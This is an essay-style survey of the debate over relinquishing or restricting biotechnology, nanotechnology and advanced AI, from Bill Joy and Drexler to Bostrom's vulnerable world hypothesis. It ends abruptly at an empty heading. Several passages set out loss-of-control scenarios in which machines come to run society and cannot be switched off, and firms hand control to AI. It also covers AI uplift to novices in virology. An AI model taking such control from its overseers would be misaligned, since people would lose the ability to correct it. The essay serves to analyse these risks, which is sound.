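# Should dangerous technologies be relinquished or restricted? The arguments over biotechnology, nanotechnology, advanced AI and competitive development

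## The question and where it came from

Suppose a new method of rewriting genes would let doctors cure most inherited diseases, but would also let one trained person with a small laboratory start an epidemic that kills hundreds of millions. Should a society let anyone develop it? Does the answer change if rival companies each gain by developing it first? Writers have asked these questions about biotechnology, molecule-sized machines and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that certain technologies are dangerous enough that people should give them up or tightly control them. Others reply that control would fail, sacrifice too much, or require a tyranny to enforce it.

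The argument took its present form with Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy proposed that people stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge altogether. He was himself a technologist. He had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student and later co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist when he wrote the essay.

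### From Drexler to Joy

The engineer Eric Drexler described a version of this worry before the essay did, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized nanotechnology. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. If one escaped and copied itself without limit, it might outcompete and consume natural life, an outcome that became known as "gray goo". Drexler expected a dangerous interval because a destructive replicator would be much easier to design than a defense against it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He still opposed halting the research. He wanted the democracies to keep the lead and use the time to build automated defenses.

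Joy recalled that reading the book in the 1980s had reassured him, because so much abundance seemed to be coming. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he turned to software. A conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 unsettled him. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that technical progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Even if he was right, unconscious machines could still displace people. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled Joy more than anything else in it. Readers learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote the passage.

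Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor at Berkeley, killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a scholarly study of his views. The injured included the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his manifesto, and The Washington Post (1995) ran it that September. The passage that Kurzweil quoted begins by assuming that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, and then considers two cases.

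In one case, the machines make their own decisions. Kaczynski thought people would let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions gave better results, without the machines rebelling or anyone deliberately handing over power. Society would meanwhile grow so complicated that no human could run it, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other case, people keep control, but only a small elite who no longer need anybody else's labor. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, while a kindly one would look after them, keep them busy with hobbies and treat their discontent as an illness, so that they lived like domestic animals.

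Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. The distinction is fair, because the passage only forecasts what might happen if such machines arrive, without estimating how likely either case is. The manifesto's conclusion that people should bring down industrial society as a whole and accept the resulting deaths comes a few paragraphs later, and someone can reject it while taking the forecast seriously.

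Around the same time, Joy found a related argument in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed the machines. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. By his account, almost all of them died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people could no longer afford them and would starve.

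Moravec added that markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. In an earlier article, *The Age of Robots* (1993), he had described how taxes on fully automated companies would pay for pensions and the retirement age would fall gradually toward birth. Joy disagreed with Moravec less about what was coming than about whether it was bad. He quoted the caveat about taxes but still called the picture a textbook dystopia, partly because Moravec went on to predict that robots would eventually succeed humanity anyway.

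Both passages describe people losing control without anyone choosing it, and the idea has lasted. *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture from late 2026 by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, starts from a company that can do nearly everything without human labor. If human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong reason to give up control, and so do the owners of every competitor. This argument combines the gradual loss of control that Kaczynski described with the market competition that Moravec described.

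Joy also changed his mind about nanotechnology in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book, found he had forgotten most of its section on dangers, and judged the risks greater than Drexler had. That October he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). In the talk he already warned that small groups would be able to use the new technologies, which would make them harder to control than nuclear weapons. But he ended with a call for discussion, and did not propose giving anything up until the *Wired* essay.

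The essay drew attention largely because of who had written it. The reporter John Markoff (2000) observed on the day the magazine went on sale that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, each time saying that the next generation was the really different one. That history is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it does not establish whether a particular new technology is different, and Joy's whole case was that these technologies were.

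### What Joy meant by genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy grouped three fields together because he thought each would produce things that copy themselves. *Genetic engineering* means changing an organism's DNA to add, remove or alter its traits. It was well established in 2000, when, by Joy's account, more than half the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life. Joy worried less about crops than about a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a grieving molecular biologist builds a disease that kills selectively. As of 2026, genetic engineering is routine in agriculture and medicine, approved treatments edit patients' own genes, and no designed plague is known to have appeared.

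*Molecular nanotechnology* was Drexler's idea of building with assemblers. Most of what is now called nanotechnology has little to do with it. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that the word often refers to materials science and small devices. It also points out that carbon nanotubes and scanning tunneling microscopes count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, yet neither offers a programmable way to manufacture large objects. Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but as of 2026 nobody has built one. Drexler revised part of the picture in a paper that the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes. He said that large-scale molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines. If that is right, gray goo would exist only if someone set out to make it, which Drexler still thought the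 laws of physics allowed.

Joy used *robotics* to mean intelligent machines that could do human work and then build improved copies of themselves, which he thought possible by 2030. Machine intelligence has since advanced faster than robot bodies. *The Silent Consensus* recounts that by late 2026 AI systems were finding critical flaws in the software that runs the internet. Most of the argument Joy began is now about AI.

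### The terms of the argument

All these technologies are *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both good and harmful ends, but so is nearly everything else. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, lists trucks, boots and warm clothes beside nanotechnology in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. A warm coat can keep a child from freezing or help an army fight through the winter. Calling a technology dual use is therefore only a start, and the argument has to depend mainly on how large the harm could be and how easily someone could cause it.

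*Relinquishment* is deciding not to develop a technology, or not to seek the knowledge behind it, although it could be done. Parents who can afford a swimming pool but decide against one because they have a toddler have relinquished it. A person who declines a genetic test for an incurable disease has relinquished knowledge. Joy used the word a little loosely, since he wrote of "limiting" both development and the pursuit of knowledge, and limiting something can be much milder than giving it up. *Restriction* means setting these milder rules, which govern who may develop a technology, how, how fast or for what use. Requiring a license to drive is a restriction on cars.

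A *moratorium* is a halt for a set time or until some condition is met, as when a town closes a beach until the water tests clean. In the best-known attempt in AI, the signatories of a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, or failing that, a government moratorium. Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, says the letter had 30,000 signatures by that April. He also says that the precautions researchers were then urging, including slowing down, will obviously never happen.

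The remaining terms describe how development proceeds when nobody stops it. *Open development* is development that anyone may pursue without permission, usually with the results published or shared, as with cooking. In *competitive development*, several parties each gain by finishing before the others, like two newspapers chasing the same story. Either can occur without the other, though people sometimes speak as if they were the same. Two secret weapons laboratories can race each other, and volunteers can write an encyclopedia in public without racing anyone.

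### Three questions that often run together

The debate over restricting dangerous technologies involves three questions: whether restraint would be good if everyone kept to it, whether anyone can bring it about, and whether one party should hold back alone if the others carry on. Answering one leaves the other two largely unsettled. At a concert where everyone is standing, the whole crowd might see just as well sitting down, and with less effort. That doesn't mean anyone can get them all to sit, and a person who sits down alone can't see the stage.

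Drexler had already made most of these arguments in 1986. He argued that a researcher who abstains changes little, because others carry the work forward. A country that suppresses research may well succeed, but that would let a more repressive state take the lead. He thought a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but almost impossible. Biochemistry leads by small steps to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, so there is no natural place to stop, and inspectors would have to look for microscopic machines and intangible software. Imposing a ban by force would mean conquering states that have nuclear weapons, and then trusting the conqueror to restrain itself. These objections concern the problems of reaching a world of restraint or of going first, and don't show that such a world would be bad to live in. Drexler did want "selective, intelligently targeted delay".

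Joy thought restraint was desirable but was unsure it could be achieved. In his essay, he called the problem of verifying it difficult but not unsolvable, yet he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. His favorite example of unilateral restraint was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that developed them would be arming its enemies. Holding back alone makes more sense when rivals would otherwise copy the leader than when they are about to develop the technology themselves.

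Even Kaczynski had to face the problem of acting alone. He conceded that an attack on industrial society might leave dictators in charge of what remained, but he argued that the risk was worth taking, a view very few people have shared.

The same questions arise in the current argument over AI. The Jakarta Post's *How to stop the AI-pocalypse* (2026), an opinion piece, treats the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would do better if all stopped. Coordination across the industry might solve that, but the United States would still have to worry about China. The piece recommends a global agreement but adds that even without one, the United States has no reason to go at full speed. This implies that the dilemma may not describe the two countries correctly. The support for this is thin, since the piece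 cites only one precedent, that the only war in which anyone has used atomic bombs took place when one country had a monopoly on them.

The main camps disagree about which of the three questions is decisive. Joy and other advocates of relinquishment would give up the most dangerous lines of research. A larger group would restrict the research or pause it. Drexler and others want protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, while defenders of open development expect wide access to protect people better than control does. Others think no one can stop these technologies. Moravec took this view in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a Stanford symposium where he replied to Joy. He put the possibility of stopping them at "essentially zero", because a company that makes one process a tiny bit better grows at the expense of a company that does not.

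## Bill Joy's argument for giving up some lines of research

Joy never laid his argument out in steps. He told it as a memoir, with long quotations and memories of his grandmother, so anyone who wants to test it has to put it in order first. It goes roughly like this:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so a small mistake or a small attack can grow into an enormous one.
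2. Anyone with the right knowledge can use these technologies for mass destruction, without rare materials or large facilities.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm that only states could do before.
4. Leaving Earth would not solve the problem.
5. Building shields against these technologies would not solve it either.
6. So the only realistic course is to limit the most dangerous technologies, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

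Joy's name for the danger was "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", meaning mass harm that takes only know-how.

Joy reached his conclusion by elimination, ruling out escape and defense, which left relinquishment. That works only if there are no other options. The danger also has to be likely enough to justify giving up cures and wealth, which Joy agreed were real benefits, and he relied on other people's estimates of that likelihood. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Leslie was considering many kinds of danger, and Joy gave no calculation behind Kurzweil's figure. Neither estimate shows how much of the risk comes from the three technologies Joy wanted to limit.

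### Self-replication and gray goo

Joy wrote that a bomb goes off only once, while one self-copying machine can become many. A machine whose numbers double every hour would go from one to more than 16 million in a day. Joy had seen runaway copying in his work on computer networks, where it might at worst take down the network, and he feared it would do more damage in the physical world.

In genetics the premise is true, since organisms already reproduce. In nanotechnology it led to the fear of gray goo. Joy quoted Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce all life on Earth to dust "in a matter of days". Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined this warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He began with how fast such machines could multiply if nothing stopped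 them. He estimated that the simplest plausible one would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

If each machine takes a time τ to copy itself, the total mass M grows from its starting value M₀ as M = M₀ × e^(t/τ). Reaching mass M therefore takes τ × ln(M/M₀). Freitas started with one machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and stopped at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the most that the carbon in all living things would allow. The logarithm is about 76, so with a copying time of 100 seconds, the machines could in theory consume all living things in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

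Machines spreading on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe. Someone who planted them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance protects people much better from an accident than from an attack.

Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas estimated that building these machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, for the designs foreseeable at the time. In the last doubling, the machines would consume the remaining half of the living world and release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If its surface were 4°C warmer, the Earth would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. At that rate, shedding the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

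Faster machines would run hotter. Machines that finished in about two weeks would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which would spoil much of what they were eating. They could avoid this only by wasting about a thousandth as much energy, and Freitas knew of no design that could do so.

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would allow early detection, but one leaves very little time. In the "gray dust" scenario, solar-powered machines float in the air and build copies of themselves from the carbon in it. If we ignore the time they need to spread, they could dim the sunlight detectably after 1.85 days and blanket the sky about three and a half hours later. Freitas thought better dust monitors would catch them sooner. He also described a fleet of airborne cleaning robots, which would have to be built in advance, with 88 kilograms of them launched from each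 of a million sites.

Freitas thought gray goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because machines able to eat every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate effort to design. Even so, he called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for themselves and reproduce, since they are the most direct route to gray goo. The moratorium would have exempted biology and computer simulations.

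### Could anyone build an assembler?

Freitas's numbers depend on assemblers being possible, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought they were not. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms in place at once to control a chemical reaction, and that so small a space has no room for that many "fingers". He also argued that because the fingers would be made of atoms, the atom they were moving would often stick to them. He called these the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems.

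Drexler, Freitas and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine could hold one in place and bring the other to it on a single tip. They granted that some atoms would stick, but saw no reason all of them should. They also argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins, puts molecules together precisely.

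By 2003 Smalley had accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that ribosomes work in water, and that living things can't make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead. Drexler answered that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, so his machines would need neither water nor enzymes. Smalley thought most attempts would yield the wrong product.

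The ribosome is good evidence that molecules can be assembled precisely, but little evidence that anyone can build a dry, diamond-like machine that does so and copies itself. The writer Steven Edwards later complained that Drexler's main technical book describes a manipulator arm of four million atoms without specifying which atoms they are or how to join them. Without a design, Drexler and Smalley had little to test. If Smalley was right, the only replicators at this scale are more or less biological, and the worry is about genetics rather than nanotechnology.

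In 2004 Drexler changed his mind, which removed much of the reason to build such machines. He and his co-author Chris Phoenix thought free-living replicators were needlessly complicated and inefficient. They thought a better system would look like a desktop factory, with specialized machines fixed in place and conveyor belts moving parts between them. It would stop if cut off from its power and materials. The same year, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged that self-replicating machines were too far off for regulators to worry about.

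Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected more broadly that anything that replicates depends on surroundings it did not create. They gave the example of an invasive seaweed spreading off France and California, which thrives because it has found a suitable sea floor where nothing eats it. The first artificial replicators would be feeble and would depend on carefully controlled surroundings. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and human hosts can organize against it.

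This argument is persuasive about machines, which would have to start from nothing, but less so about engineered germs, which inherit hundreds of millions of years of adaptation from the organisms they come from. A virus that dies out can also kill a great many people first, and someone who built it as a weapon might not care whether it lasted.

### Is knowledge enough?

Joy contrasted these technologies with the weapons of the 20th century. A nuclear bomb required materials that almost nobody could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programs. By contrast, people can copy ideas freely, without mining or refining anything.

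So far, this has turned out to be wrong about building AI. The most capable systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips and data centers. But a trained system is a set of files, and anyone who gets hold of them can run the system with far less hardware than it took to train.

Joy's premise matters most in biology. Novices there often lack tacit skill, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. A beginner can follow a bread recipe exactly and still not know how the dough should feel. AI might supply some of that skill, since a novice can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next.

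Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real, fully equipped laboratory. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each eight weeks to work alone through tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to only the internet, and the other 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

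Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It did seem to help people make partial progress. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain the differences. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

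With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it would probably have detected an enormous one. Those nine, about one novice in 17, completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. However, they were given a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to find.

Results were quite different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer, without doing any lab work. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent and often brought them close to or above expert level. The one exception was a long virology exercise in which participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Novices without AI did about as well on it, perhaps because AI's main advantage had been finding the right paper.

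Joy was wrong that knowledge alone is enough, but lack of knowledge was one of the barriers, and AI has lowered it faster than it has lowered the barrier of practical skill. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so it offers little reassurance about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Escape, defense and the options Joy left out

Joy discussed leaving Earth only briefly. He wrote that some serious people were already suggesting that humanity colonize the galaxy using self-replicating probes. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, nearly all of humanity, and suspected that the settlers' problems would go with them or reach them later. That suspicion is reasonable for intelligent machines, which could travel too, but weaker for a plague, which a distant colony might well survive. However, nobody has a self-sustaining colony, and building self-replicating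 probes would require one of the technologies Joy wanted to avoid.

Joy rejected shields because he expected them to come too late and to be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. Even if he was right about both escape and shields, his conclusion does not quite follow, because a society can also regulate, inspect, license and punish, and it can combine imperfect rules with imperfect defenses. Joy considered regulation mostly in a footnote, where he cited an argument that liability would not work because no developer could ever pay for destroying all life on Earth, which would leave only government regulation. He called this "not a comforting thought" and did not take it further there.

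Joy's remedy also included a good deal of regulation. He wanted inspections of laboratories and computer networks, a code of conduct for scientists like the Hippocratic oath, and people brave enough to report violations. Kurzweil, who would give up only much narrower applications, also wanted professional guidelines and oversight by regulators. The two men differed mainly over how much to forbid. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical book, opposes Joy more strongly, arguing that attempts to block nanotechnology would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defenses. If that is right, trying to give up a field could be worse than doing nothing, but this argument depends on the attempt failing.

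### Can anyone judge a technology in advance?

Joy's plan requires people to decide which technologies are too dangerous before they exist. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos replied that people are very bad at this. In 1963 he and his colleagues built computers that many people could use at once, to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, began as a way to avoid buying more computers. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which was not the goal. Dertouzos added that hindsight doesn't help much either, since people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance. He would stop research only when a danger was imminent and based on more than imagination.

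Inventors often misjudge what their inventions will be used for, which is a reason to doubt confident promises of benefit as much as confident warnings of harm. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a danger grows slowly or when people can undo the damage. It is much less sensible with something that copies itself, because the first clear evidence might be the disaster. Joy thought the decisive breakthrough could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had.

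In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil agreed that Joy was wrong to propose giving up whole fields, but disagreed with Dertouzos's reason. Kurzweil wrote that nobody has to anticipate every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make new pathogens. Dertouzos answered that technology doesn't change people, and that the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through the ages.

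A constant ratio would not answer Joy's worry that the same few people would be able to do much more damage. If one person in a million would kill as many others as possible, there are about 8,000 such people today. With knives, they might kill tens of thousands between them. If each could start an epidemic, one of them could do more harm than all 8,000 with knives.

Brown and Duguid agreed with Dertouzos that forecasts go wrong. They blamed the "tunnel vision" of forecasters who follow a single technology in a straight line and ignore everything around it. In 1940 a physicist named R. M. Langer predicted cars that ran on a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because costs, protests, politics and rival fuels had limited construction.

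Brown and Duguid's best example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, enthusiasts and opponents both assumed that nothing could stop it. Then European governments put up barriers, Indian protesters targeted seed companies, and consumers refused the products. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it shouldn't have. These were checks on technology of the kind Joy had not seen. But the example also shows how hard such checks are to predict. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who had declared food biotechnology dead, and modified crops are now routine in many countries.

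They also warned against overreacting. Around 1800, Thomas Malthus calculated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, far outrunning the food supply. Population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Meanwhile, his reasoning helped justify harsh treatment of the poor. They feared that exaggerating the new dangers could make civil liberties seem like a luxury.

Joy could have accepted most of this, since people adapt partly because somebody warns them, and his essay was a warning. A more serious problem is that the restraints Brown and Duguid described act on businesses, which need customers and permits. Boycotts and labels don't restrain a person working alone who wants to cause harm. Brown and Duguid also argued that laboratories watch one another and spread the knowledge needed for countermeasures. That argument is more relevant, but it assumes that the dangerous work happens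 inside this network of laboratories.

### Joy's forecasts and the state of his premises

Joy put dates on several of his predictions, so it is possible to compare them with what happened.

| What Joy expected in 2000 | By | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics made of single molecules matures and earns a great deal of money | about 2010 | It did not, and silicon chips kept improving instead |
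| A breakthrough to assemblers | 2020 | Nobody has built one |
| Machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, built in quantity | 2030 | Roughly true already of the fastest AI chips, on simple arithmetic |
| An intelligent robot | 2030 | Machine intelligence has come a long way, but robot bodies lag behind |

Joy's predictions about nanotechnology were poor, as were those of others in the field. Kurzweil reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. Joy was about right on computing power, but he wrongly expected it to come from molecular electronics.

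Joy's forecast about machine intelligence has held up better than those of his critics. Dertouzos saw nothing on the research horizon that would lead to intelligent machines, though he conceded in his exchange with Kurzweil that nobody really knew. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference of robotics experts who rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. AI systems now converse fluently, and Hong and colleagues note that the best ones outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Waiting to act until experts saw intelligent machines coming would have left very little time to prepare.

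Joy's case is therefore much weaker than it was in 2000 where it rests on gray goo, and his claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough was always too strong. His claim that no other remedy was realistic was also weak from the start, because he hardly considered combining several partial ones. His premise about small groups has become stronger, since AI now gives a novice much of the knowledge that used to take years of training, though skill and equipment are still obstacles. His expectation that machine intelligence would arrive soon enough to matter has also become stronger. His argument is still serious for engineered disease and advanced AI, but they call for different kinds of restraint, because engineering a disease takes a small laboratory, while building advanced AI, for now, takes an industry.

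## Inventions that would devastate civilization by default, and the price of preventing them

Joy worried about three particular technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked more generally what would happen if an invention from any field made it easy to destroy civilization. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributed this to luck rather than care, and pointed out that people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

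In 1945, a few months after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could go on existing or would inevitably destroy itself. LessWrong, an online forum, lists his speech as an early version of the hypothesis.

### Easy nukes

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

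Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed professors and students would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover it on their own. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

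Nuclear weapons are difficult to build because of physics rather than any human decision, and in 1933 nobody knew they would be. The energy itself is cheap, since a kiloton of explosive energy would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculated in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half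 that share of humanity. The Great Depression cut world output by 15 percent at most.

The default condition is more or less the world as it is now, and it has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
2. No mechanism reliably solves problems between states when their vital security is at stake.
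3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely out for money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The hypothesis allows that devastation could be prevented, so a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. Bostrom regarded the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

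### Four kinds of vulnerability

In "easy nukes", which Bostrom labels Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. How easy an attack must be to threaten civilization depends on how much damage it does. Most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

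In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. Each Cold War superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because the other side couldn't find its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, a superpower could have survived fairly well by striking first, but would have lost everything if it waited and the other side attacked. Even governments that wanted peace might then have attacked out of fear of each other. Bostrom mentions in a note that a race to build superintelligent AI could create similar pressure to accept risks.

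In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it actually is, and the world might face 15 or 20°C of warming rather than about 3°C. Billions of people driving cars and heating their homes would bring this about without any powerful actor, though none of them would do noticeable harm alone.

The remaining kind (Type-0) is an accident that careful people fail to foresee. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954, weapons scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT, and it released 15 because they had overlooked what one form of lithium would contribute. If the atmosphere could burn and the earlier calculation had missed it, the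 first nuclear test would have ended life on Earth in 1945.

Bostrom doesn't consider even that a pure accident, because wartime leaders who knew of a 1 percent risk might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. His clearer example of one is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but they could be wrong here too.

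Each kind needs a different remedy, because watching every citizen would do nothing to stop a government that has good reason to strike first, and a peace treaty would do nothing to stop a lone poisoner. Joy worried mostly about Type-1 vulnerabilities, which are also the subject of most of the argument that followed Bostrom's paper.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p per year of trying and succeeding. The chance that at least one of them does so within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

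If 100,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of devastating civilization, the probability that none of them succeeds in a year is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.905. The risk that at least one succeeds is therefore about 9.5 percent per year and about 63 percent over ten years, even though almost all of these people are harmless.

| People with the means | Yearly chance for each person | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
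|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the number of people with access by a factor of ten has the same effect as making each of them ten times less likely to attack.

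*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contains a similar calculation for an engineered plague. If 180,000 people could make one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, civilization would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. If making one took a billion dollars, only the 2,755 people and families with that much money could do it, and civilization would have an even chance of lasting 251 years.

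In testimony to Congress, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) estimated that about 5,000 people could make most known viruses for which instructions exist. He started from the more than two million people who had earned doctorates in relevant fields over 30 years. He assumed that one in 20 had trained in growing mammalian cells, and that one in 20 of those was skilled enough to follow instructions for assembling a virus.

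It doesn't mean that 5,000 people could devastate civilization, because they would need to know which virus to make. Esvelt's later report *Delay, Detect, Defend* acknowledges that nobody yet knows of a credible candidate for a new pandemic, but warns that some research projects aim to identify one publicly. He expected tens of thousands of people to have the information to start a pandemic single-handedly within a decade. He estimated that screening all orders for synthetic DNA could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In the table, a hundredfold cut would reduce the number of people from 100,000 to 1,000, and the ten-year risk from 63 percent to 1 percent.

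Much less is known about motive. One in a million is a round number that nobody has measured. Esvelt told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people who want to kill everyone are more common than one might think, but wanting to do it is very different from spending years learning how. The calculation also assumes that skill and malice are unrelated, when the patience and stability needed to finish a doctorate may exclude some potential attackers. On the other hand, it assumes that attackers act independently, when one famous attack could inspire more. The calculation is useful for showing how quickly the risk changes, but not as a forecast.

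### Why relinquishment would not be enough

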